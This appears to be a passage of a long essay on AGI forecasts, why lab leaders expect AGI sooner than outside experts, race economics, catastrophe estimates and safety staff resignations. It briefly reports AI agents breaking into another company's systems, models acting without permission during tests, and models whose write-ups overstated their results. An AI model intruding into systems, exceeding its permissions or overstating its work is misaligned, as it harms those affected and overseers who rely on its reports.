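Legg's minimal AGI is much easier to reach than the panel's version. A system that could do the work of an average accountant, lawyer and translator, but cost ten times as much, might meet Legg's definition but not the panel's. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects "full AGI", which could also develop new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would come between 2031 and 2034, still 13 to 19 years before the panel's dates.

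Hassabis's definition is in one way harder to meet than the panel's. He has proposed testing whether an AI that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later. A company could sell a system that outdoes most professionals but fails this test. Yet he expects AI to meet his definition about twenty years sooner than the panel expects it to meet theirs.

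The panel's 2050 date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. If we remove that condition by combining the typical expert's answers, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

On the other hand, the wording of the question may have made the panel's dates later. Panelists had to say when more than half the panel would *agree* that AGI existed. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the experts will argue about it for five years should answer 2040.

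Such arguments have already started. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted in 2025 that some AI company would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027 (quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*). In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, joined Brockman in saying that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither defined the term and that there is no generally accepted test.

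An earlier question to the panel had a similar problem. It asked which of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 the panel would later choose as the closest match. Experts gave an average of 23% to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks, but this is not the chance that the scenario comes true. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised this framing. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say that the institute then revised its report.

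Differences in definition and wording therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Timing explains a little more, because the panel answered about five months before Hassabis gave his forecast, and he had shortened his timeline during those months.

### Do people inside the companies disagree with outsiders?

If selection or inside knowledge matters, people who work at AI companies should have shorter timelines than other experts. The institute's summary of the 2026 survey does not break down the AGI dates by employer. In the panel's first three surveys, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

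This is a weak test of what AGI builders think. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute invited, but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers extra weight to compensate, and the main results stayed the same. But the weighting works only if the staff who answered think like those who didn't. Staff who expect AGI within two years may be less likely to answer because they see little point in a monthly survey about 2040.

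If ordinary staff do think much like outsiders, the very short timelines come mainly from the leaders. Selection could explain that, because founding an AGI company in 2010 took more conviction than accepting a job at one in 2024. Incentives could also explain it, because leaders speak for their companies and may benefit from predicting AGI soon, while the panel pays its members for accuracy. Inside knowledge would explain it less well, at least where staff see the same results as their bosses.

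The leaders also disagreed with one another. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August, Hassabis said that AGI might be five to ten years away. Both ran leading laboratories and could see what the best models did. They may have been using different definitions, but they also seem to have interpreted similar evidence differently.

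### Does the promised date keep receding?

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected technology executives of keeping the breakthrough "always the same amount of time away". If so, an executive who promised in 2020 that AGI was five years away would still have put it five years away in 2025.

Hassabis, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. In August 2025, it put AGI between 2030 and 2035. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and by October he said two to three. His latest forecast puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, so the end of his range moved six years earlier in 14 months.

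Legg's date for AGI has barely changed. Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg's Vision*, reports that Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, as he had before. Losey describes AGI as a machine equal to human intelligence in every respect, but Legg now applies the date to minimal AGI. If Losey was describing Legg's own definition, the date has barely changed because the goal has become easier.

Sutskever's private emails from 2017 were more hopeful than what he and Brockman told the public two years later. If they were exaggerating for the public, we would expect their private statements to be less hopeful. However, Sutskever was asking for computers at the time, so he may have had a reason to sound hopeful in private too.

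Builders have also acted as though they believe their forecasts. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind set up an institute to study what should happen after AGI, on the grounds that AGI is close. This is weak evidence of belief, because an institute costs little and makes good publicity. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are stronger evidence, but they could pay off without AGI.

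Hassabis's and Legg's employer can pay for research out of its profits and has less need to impress investors than OpenAI does, so an incentive to say AGI is coming soon doesn't explain their forecasts very well. That incentive may matter more for leaders who are raising money.

Outsiders' views have moved slowly toward the builders'. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means something comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Inside knowledge gradually becoming public would cause this kind of shift, but so would any run of good news.

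### How the optimists' short forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was largely self-selected for optimism.

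| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

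Of these, they were too optimistic only about the software repairs. They were far too pessimistic about revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it only to about $19 billion.

They weren't overconfident about the benchmarks either. People could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did.

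So a group selected for optimism was not too optimistic in its one-year forecasts, though its most optimistic members were no more accurate than the rest. People who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.01, against 0.06 for the others, a negligible difference given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2 (higher is better).

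Accurate short-term forecasts may reveal little about timelines because people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two such people could forecast the same scores for next year while disagreeing about how much progress toward AGI those scores would show.

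### Outsiders and the Millennium problems

The experts on the panel have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025, they forecast that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a test of only 15 problems. The experts typically forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

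Mathematics also supplied a harder test, the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), asked 277 experts that August and September how likely AI was to solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. The typical expert said 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose typical answer for a problem of this kind was later, about 2054.

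It took about a year. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company's GPT-6 Astra then converted the proof into a computer-checkable form and verified it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain tools for computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the day after the announcement.

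A 20% chance by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the period, implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026. One surprise would not discredit the panel, but the experts also underestimated progress on the programming and mathematics benchmarks, so bad luck is not a convincing explanation.

Some optimists did better. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made it in July 2025.

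### What company leaders got wrong

The leaders' specific predictions have been less accurate than their general view that progress would be fast. Murphy and colleagues collected several of these predictions, and AI Forecast Ledger graded some in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

| Who | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
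| Amodei | AI writing 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | A year left |
| Amodei | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years of May 2025 | Not so far |
| Altman | AGI probably during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029 | Two years left |
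| Musk | AI and robots doing all jobs by about 2030 | Four years left |

None of the three predictions that have come due was right. But the ledger is meant to record "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the most extreme ones. Judging the leaders by this list is the same kind of mistake the investors made when they looked only at projects that went ahead. The ledger also has only five settled predictions and relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts.

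Todd looked at more forecasts and judged the leaders less harshly. He found that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, so AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody knows whether a rule based on 18 months of forecasts works over a decade, but the correction would have to be much larger to push AGI back to 2050.

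The leaders' missed predictions suggest that they are too optimistic about dates, as we would expect from selection. That doesn't mean outsiders would have been a better guide, since their errors were larger and in the other direction.

### What only the companies can see

There is good evidence that at least one company has important private information. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

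An outsider who didn't know about this would expect AGI too late, but the effect isn't large enough to explain the whole gap. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away. If progress everywhere permanently doubled in speed, those 24 years would shrink to 12 and AGI would arrive in 2038, still about ten years later than Hassabis expects. Further acceleration could close the gap, but nobody has observed it yet, so a forecast that relies on it depends heavily on the forecaster's prior.

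METR also said that Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models understated the acceleration. This doesn't fit the idea that the company always exaggerates its progress, although a company has a reason to understate it in a report about risk.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports less impressive results. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

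Both findings can be right, because METR measured progress on tasks with a clear goal, while Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a good new idea and recognise it. METR's is the better evidence about the speed of progress, because Epoch AI tried only one invention and the laboratories have stronger models than they release. But Epoch AI's test is closer to what Hassabis means by AGI, and to much of the work that professionals do. The proofs are weaker evidence on this question than their fame suggests, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, and there is no such check for a business plan or a research programme.

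In November, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company can use private data to measure how fast its models have been improving, but it must judge how long that will last, and selection can affect the judgment even of people with excellent data.

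### Discounting an optimist who has been right

A good record is a reason to give builders' forecasts more weight. In the formula for correcting a racer's estimate, m + k(x − m), m is the panel's date of 2050, x is a builder's date of 2029, and k is the weight we give the builder's forecast. If k is one half, the corrected date is about 2040. If we raise k to 0.8 because of the builder's record, the date becomes 2033. The panel's own misses are a reason to change m too. With m at 2040 and k at 0.8, the date is 2031. These dates are only illustrations, because the panel and the builders define AGI differently.

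AGI builders' forecasts deserve less than full weight, partly because selection affects track records as well as opinions. Suppose 64 founders each forecast the answers to three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average, eight of them will get all three right. If only those eight stay in business, every founder a journalist can interview will have a perfect record, but their next forecast will be no better than another coin toss. AGI founders don't guess at random, but they are famous because AI progressed quickly, and journalists would be interviewing other people if it had stalled in 2015.

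The recent successful forecasts are also not fully independent. Todd explains that many of his own forecasts were too slow because in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Anyone who bet on it lasting was likely to be right about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics together. These three correct forecasts are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than three independent ones.

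The weight given to builders' forecasts should also depend on the subject. Builders have earned a lot of weight on how fast AI will improve at programming and mathematics over the next year or two, but less on when AGI will arrive, because that depends on whether AI will do as well at work that is hard to check.

A fairer test would use recent recruits who see the companies' private results but joined for reasons other than expecting AGI. If they arrived with long timelines and came to share Hassabis's after seeing the same evidence, that would be a good reason to think that builders know more, provided that the unconvinced had not already left. If their timelines stayed long, selection would be the better explanation. Companies could run this test by asking new employees on their first day when they expect AGI, then asking again every year, even after they leave.

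## What attitudes to risk do the AGI racers bring?

Several of the people who expect AGI soonest also think it could end in catastrophe. Adding that danger to the basic race helps to show why they might build it anyway. Suppose that reaching the goal causes a disaster with probability q, and that the winner then gets no prize and suffers a loss D. Success is worth (1 − q)b − qD on average, so the break-even belief becomes

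p* = c / (λ[(1 − q)b − qD]).

If D is $450 million in the usual race for a $50 million prize, the possible prize and the possible loss each average $45 million for someone who puts q at 10%. They cancel out, so she should stay out even if she is certain that the goal is feasible.

Other people might join for different reasons. One thinks the danger is only 2%, which gives her a break-even belief of 12.5%. Another puts it at 10% but counts only his own share of the loss, which is a tenth of the total, so his break-even belief is 12.3%. A third also puts the danger at 10% and counts the whole loss, but she is sure that if the goal can be reached, a rival will reach it anyway with the same risk. The loss then doesn't depend on what she does, so her break-even belief is 11.1%.

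People may join a race because they are optimistic, because they enjoy a gamble, or because losses trouble them less than they trouble most people. An observer who only sees them join can't tell which reason each person had.

### Do founders like risk, or mind losses less?

*Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. On a scale from 0 to 10, the entrepreneurs rated their willingness to take risks highest and the employees rated theirs lowest. Everyone also chose between gambles, knowing that some participants would be paid according to their choices.

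| Attitude | The choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk aversion (disliking variability) | A 50% chance of €300, or a sum between €25 and €250 for certain | Entrepreneurs and managers chose alike, and employees were more cautious |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) | A coin toss that wins €6 or loses between €1 and €10, or no bet | Entrepreneurs were slightly less loss averse than the other groups |
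| Ambiguity aversion (disliking unknown odds) | A bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or on one with an unknown mixture | People with similar backgrounds did not differ |

Entrepreneurs differed from managers only in being slightly less averse to losses. On average, entrepreneurs weighed losses 1.11 times as heavily as gains, managers 1.18 times and employees 1.23 times. A person with the entrepreneurs' average would accept a coin toss to win €6 or lose up to €5.40, while one with the employees' average would risk losing up to €4.90.

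A difference of this size would hardly change a research race. If a racer feels each dollar of cost as a loss and gives losses a weight of ℓ, the break-even belief in the basic race rises to ℓc/(λb). That is 11.1% with the entrepreneurs' average weight and 12.3% with the employees'. Ana, racing alone from a starting belief of 60%, would last 12.4 years with the first weight and 11.8 years with the second. If she had started at 30%, she would have left six years earlier. Beliefs about the goal therefore seem likely to matter far more than feelings about losses.

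More surprisingly, Koudstaal and colleagues found no sign of a tolerance for unknown odds among business owners in general. One might expect a race toward an unproven technology to attract people with that tolerance, since nobody knows the odds. Most business owners, though, face nothing as uncertain as such a race.

Koudstaal and colleagues' sample also differed greatly from the founders of AGI companies. About 43% of the entrepreneurs had at most one employee. AGI founders are more like the roughly half who had incorporated their businesses than like the self-employed, and the incorporated group was less averse than managers to both risk and losses. The possible losses were tiny, and anyone chosen for payment had already earned at least €100 earlier in the session, so nobody could lose money overall. The researchers also could not establish whether people who mind losses less become entrepreneurs,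 or whether running a business makes people mind losses less.

In an experiment in China, entrepreneurs were more willing than other people to take risks that depended on trust or competition, but no more willing to take other risks. A race is a competition, so this may be the more relevant finding. But nobody has run such tests on the heads of AGI companies, and those few people may differ greatly from the average founder.

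The AGI racers' descriptions of their own attitudes to risk are a poor substitute for tests of how they choose between gambles. Across the whole Dutch sample, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their choices in the first gamble was only 0.17. People seem to mean several things by "risk", and the entrepreneurs' ratings were more closely related to their attitude to losses than to their attitude to variability.

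### When caution is a reason to race

Aversion to losses can keep a founder out of a race, but it has little effect on a company that would lose its existing business by staying out. If such a company has a business worth L at stake, and gives all losses a weight of ℓ, its break-even belief is

p* = ℓc / (λ(b + ℓL)).

For a startup that can lose only its costs, raising loss aversion ℓ from 1 to 2 doubles the break-even belief from 10% to 20%. For a company with $450 million at stake, the same change raises it only from 1% to 1.05%. If the company's managers treat research costs as an ordinary expense and count only losing the business as a loss, greater loss aversion makes them more willing to race, and the break-even belief falls to about 0.5%.

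Zuckerberg argued that being late to superintelligence would be worse than overspending. Suppose being late would cost a company $1 trillion. Spending $200 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of being late by more than 20 percentage points, even if it brought no other benefit. Someone who dislikes risk could accept this calculation, just as a cautious homeowner buys insurance.

The comparison concerns Meta's money and position, as Pichai's similar remark concerned Google's, and leaves out any harm superintelligence might do to people outside the company. An executive can therefore be prudent on behalf of shareholders while exposing everyone else to a large risk, and may not notice that risk if nobody asks about it.

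### What the leaders say about the danger

The leaders of AGI companies have talked about the danger for years. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of their earlier statements. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports what two of them told the UN Security Council.

| Who | When | What they said |
| --- | --- | --- |
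| Altman | Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
| Legg | By 2025 | Chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Amodei | By 2025 | 10–25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation |
| Musk | June 2025 | AI will most likely be good for humanity, but even if not, he would like to be alive to see it |
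| Altman | September 2026 | "We could lose control of the future to AI" |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity |

Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Some of the AGI racers' staff are more worried than the typical outside expert. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A few months earlier, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had estimated the chance of a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's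 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the typical expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, and 1% if it progresses slowly. The estimates for it happening by 2100 were 10% and 2%.

These figures may explain why optimism about feasibility often goes with pessimism about safety. Suppose two people both accept the panel's estimates for 2100, and for simplicity consider only rapid and slow progress. If one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance, the first should put the overall danger at 3.6% and the second at 9.2%, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that some researchers put the risk of extinction at effectively zero because they don't expect such a leap in AI's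 abilities. People with that view also have little reason to build AGI.

But the founders may still be more hopeful about safety than other people who took AGI seriously. Suppose five people are convinced that AGI is feasible and put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, an average of 35%. If only the first three are willing to start companies, the founders' average is about 12%. A public that doubts AGI will ever exist might say 2%. The founders would then seem alarmed next to the public, although they were the least alarmed of those who believed in AGI. The unilateralist's curse arises in the same way, because the people who act are those with the lowest estimates of the harm.

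*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes this argument about OpenAI. It says that in 2015 some people thought aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and "None of them founded OpenAI." But selection also affects who argues for the essay's own view, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. People who think the danger is almost certain are more likely to spend their careers warning about it, and to write a book about it, than people who put it at one in five.

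The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the leaders fully believe what they say. Engineers usually design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in fifty years, so a builder who calmly accepts a 10–25% chance of disaster for a whole civilisation may not have pictured that disaster happening. In 2015, talk of world-ending AI could also bring attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried donors, which might explain some of the leaders' early statements. That explanation fits their staff less well. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, writes that many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified, and that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in language models. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher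 resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

A few people in AI don't count human extinction as a loss, or at least not as a decisive one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, fell out with Musk over a similar question. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories off the record, described some influential people as indifferent to whether humans stay in charge. But she does not think most people there share this view (80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, 2026). She more often heard that the benefits would be enormous, that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, or that people wanted a financial stake in the future.

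### "Better us than them"

Many racers defend themselves by arguing that if somebody is going to build AGI, it should be somebody careful. Suppose a founder thinks their own project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, while each of four rivals' projects carries a 20% risk. Somebody will succeed, and each racer is equally likely to be first. If the founder stays out, the overall risk is 20%. If the founder joins, it is

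(1/5 × 10%) + (4/5 × 20%) = 18%.

Joining therefore seems to make the world two percentage points safer, even though the founder will probably lose.

Suppose that all five racers reason this way, and that the true risk of every project is 20%. Each thinks that joining has reduced the overall risk to 18%, but it is 20% whoever wins. Founders can make this mistake without being careless or selfish if they are too confident that they are safer than their rivals, a form of overplacement.

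Outsiders can't easily check whether one company is safer than another. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Benton writes that Anthropic had no incident as severe, but attributes this partly to luck. To the extent that luck explains the difference, it gives Anthropic's founders no reason to estimate their own risk at half of OpenAI's.

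A fifth racer also makes success come sooner. If the goal is feasible and each racer's success rate is 0.2 a year, four racers need 15 months on average and five need 12. Suppose the lost time raises every project's risk by the same fraction. If that fraction is more than one-ninth, the overall risk after the founder joins is above 20%, and joining does harm even if the founder really is twice as safe. If risk is inversely proportional to the time available, the overall risk rises to 22.5%.

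The panel's forecasts fit the idea that speed is dangerous. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who were optimistic about AI and those who were pessimistic agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the panel's rapid scenario also has much more capable AI by 2030 than the slow one, so the gap between the two does not estimate the effect of one more company.

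The founder also has to be nearly certain that somebody else will succeed. Suppose joining guarantees AGI, while staying out leaves some chance that nobody ever builds it. If the rivals have a 90% chance of succeeding without the founder, staying out carries an 18% risk, the same as joining. If their chance is lower, staying out is safer.

Each company that joins for this reason gives the next founder another rival to worry about. By June 2025, Musk had helped start two of the companies developing AI, OpenAI and xAI. That month he explained that he had been dragging his feet but had come to see that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", so he would rather take part than watch.

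The case for joining is much stronger if a careful company can make its rivals safer. It might invent safety methods that others copy, or show governments what to require. Suppose its presence cuts each rival's risk from 20% to 15%. The overall risk is then 14%. Even if the faster race raises every risk by a quarter, the overall risk is 17.5%, still lower than if the founder had stayed out. If the most important safety problems appear only in the most capable models, a company may also need to be at the front to do this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI.

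There is some evidence that being at the front of the race brings influence. After Altman and Amodei spoke at the Security Council, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that nobody could ignore their warnings "because they are right." He promised to make the control of AI central to the G20's discussions the following year. The same warning from people who had never built a large model might have carried less weight. But the American government was unmoved, and claims of influence on rivals are hard to check.

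So a founder who argues only that their own laboratory is safer has a weak case, especially if they join the race late and have a small chance of winning. In the original example, a company with a 50% chance of winning would reduce the risk to 15%, while one with a 20% chance would reduce it to 18%. The better argument is about what the company gets others to do, and a founder can be right about that even if their company isn't the safest in the race.

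### The staff who leave and the staff who stay

Employees make a similar choice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. He left the industry and urged other researchers to consider speaking up.

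Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He stayed even so. Both thought AI was dangerous, so that belief doesn't explain why they decided differently. They may have disagreed about what leaving would achieve. They also had different jobs, since Coxon's research made models more capable and Hubinger's is meant to make them safer.

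David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for them to be as rigorous as a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

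Robinson's complaint was partly about how OpenAI deals with risk. The company releases its systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. Trial and error suits a software company, which can fix most mistakes after they happen. People who have succeeded with that method may keep trusting it when a mistake could be too large to fix.

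If worried employees keep leaving, a company becomes more optimistic about safety without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and the other 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. The average among those remaining drops to 7.8% if half of the worried employees leave, and to 5% if all of them do. The company may also replace them with people who are less worried, since applicants have already read about the resignations.

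In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asks safety-minded staff to leave their jobs. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, because employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies is failing to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that one company or country must win the race, because none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

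Bengio writes that he once played down the danger because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. Unlike selection, it changes the views of people who have already joined, but it would also leave a laboratory full of people who think the danger is manageable. He is not neutral, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and writes that it needs more people.

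Whether leaving helps depends on the job. An engineer who makes models more capable speeds up the race, and companies pay so much for such people because they are hard to replace. If that engineer leaves, the race may slow a little. If an alignment researcher leaves, that could slow the race too, if Bengio is right that safety work helps companies ship their models, but it could also mean the same models appear with fewer checks. So I think the case for leaving is stronger for someone with Coxon's job than for someone with Hubinger's.

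Benton took a middle course, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluators at METR. He worries that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Evaluators have less access than employees, but they also have less reason to want the next model released on time.

So far, most of the staff who are afraid of what they are building seem to have stayed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. A handful of well-known resignations followed, though some other people will have left without saying why.

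Pay is one reason they stay. *Making Sense of the Death Race* cites salaries in the six and seven figures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Another reason is fatalism. Coxon told *TIME*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

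Selection may have a larger effect before people join a laboratory than after. Sun reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and she worries that it steers impressionable young people away from safety work and toward making AI more capable. If so, most of the cautious people missing from a laboratory's capabilities teams never joined and are in other careers, so resignation counts don't include them. She adds that technical safety research seems to have suffered less, partly because famous researchers have endorsed it.

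### Racing while asking for a slowdown

Altman and Amodei have both called for slower AI development while continuing to improve their own models, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Both have also called for talks between the United States and China. Pachocki has said he favours voluntary steps to slow down, as well as binding rules that might make every company move more carefully. These leaders would have little reason to ask for limits on themselves if they didn't care about the danger.

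Asking for a slowdown while racing is consistent with the beliefs of the founder in the earlier example. The overall risk rises from 18% to 20% if that founder alone drops out, but falls to 9% if all five racers slow down enough to halve the risk of every project. Someone who accepts those numbers should keep racing while pressing the others to agree to slow down, and slow down once they do. Benton thinks the companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to hold back, so they may need a government's help.

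But a company gives up little by publicly asking for rules when the government that matters most has said no. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or to constrain it with new global governance. The company can improve its reputation before selling shares and carry on as before. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, complained that companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make their systems more powerful.

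Steps that slow a company down are better evidence of its attitude to risk than its statements are. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission during tests. They lost time, which is what a racer can least spare. But both companies were responding to particular incidents, and OpenAI told reporters in September that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

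## Does society gain or lose when the most convinced do the racing?

Optimists in a race will waste money on some impossible goals, but they will also reach some possible ones that doubters would have abandoned. Whether people outside the race benefit depends on who pays for the failures and how the successes affect them.

### Optimists quit later and find more

Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, make a case that society gains. In their model, a large population of entrepreneurs search for something valuable. Each entrepreneur's project rises and falls in value at random, and she pays to keep working on it. She can stop at any time and keep the best version she has found so far. On average the projects don't improve, but each entrepreneur believes hers tends to. She knows the others believe the same about theirs, and thinks they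 are wrong.

Because she can always go back to her best version, a bad patch alone isn't a reason to stop. She stops when the project has fallen so far below its best that working back up to that level wouldn't be worth it. The more optimistic she is, the further she lets it fall. Optimists therefore search longer and find better results, even though their projects are no better than anyone else's.

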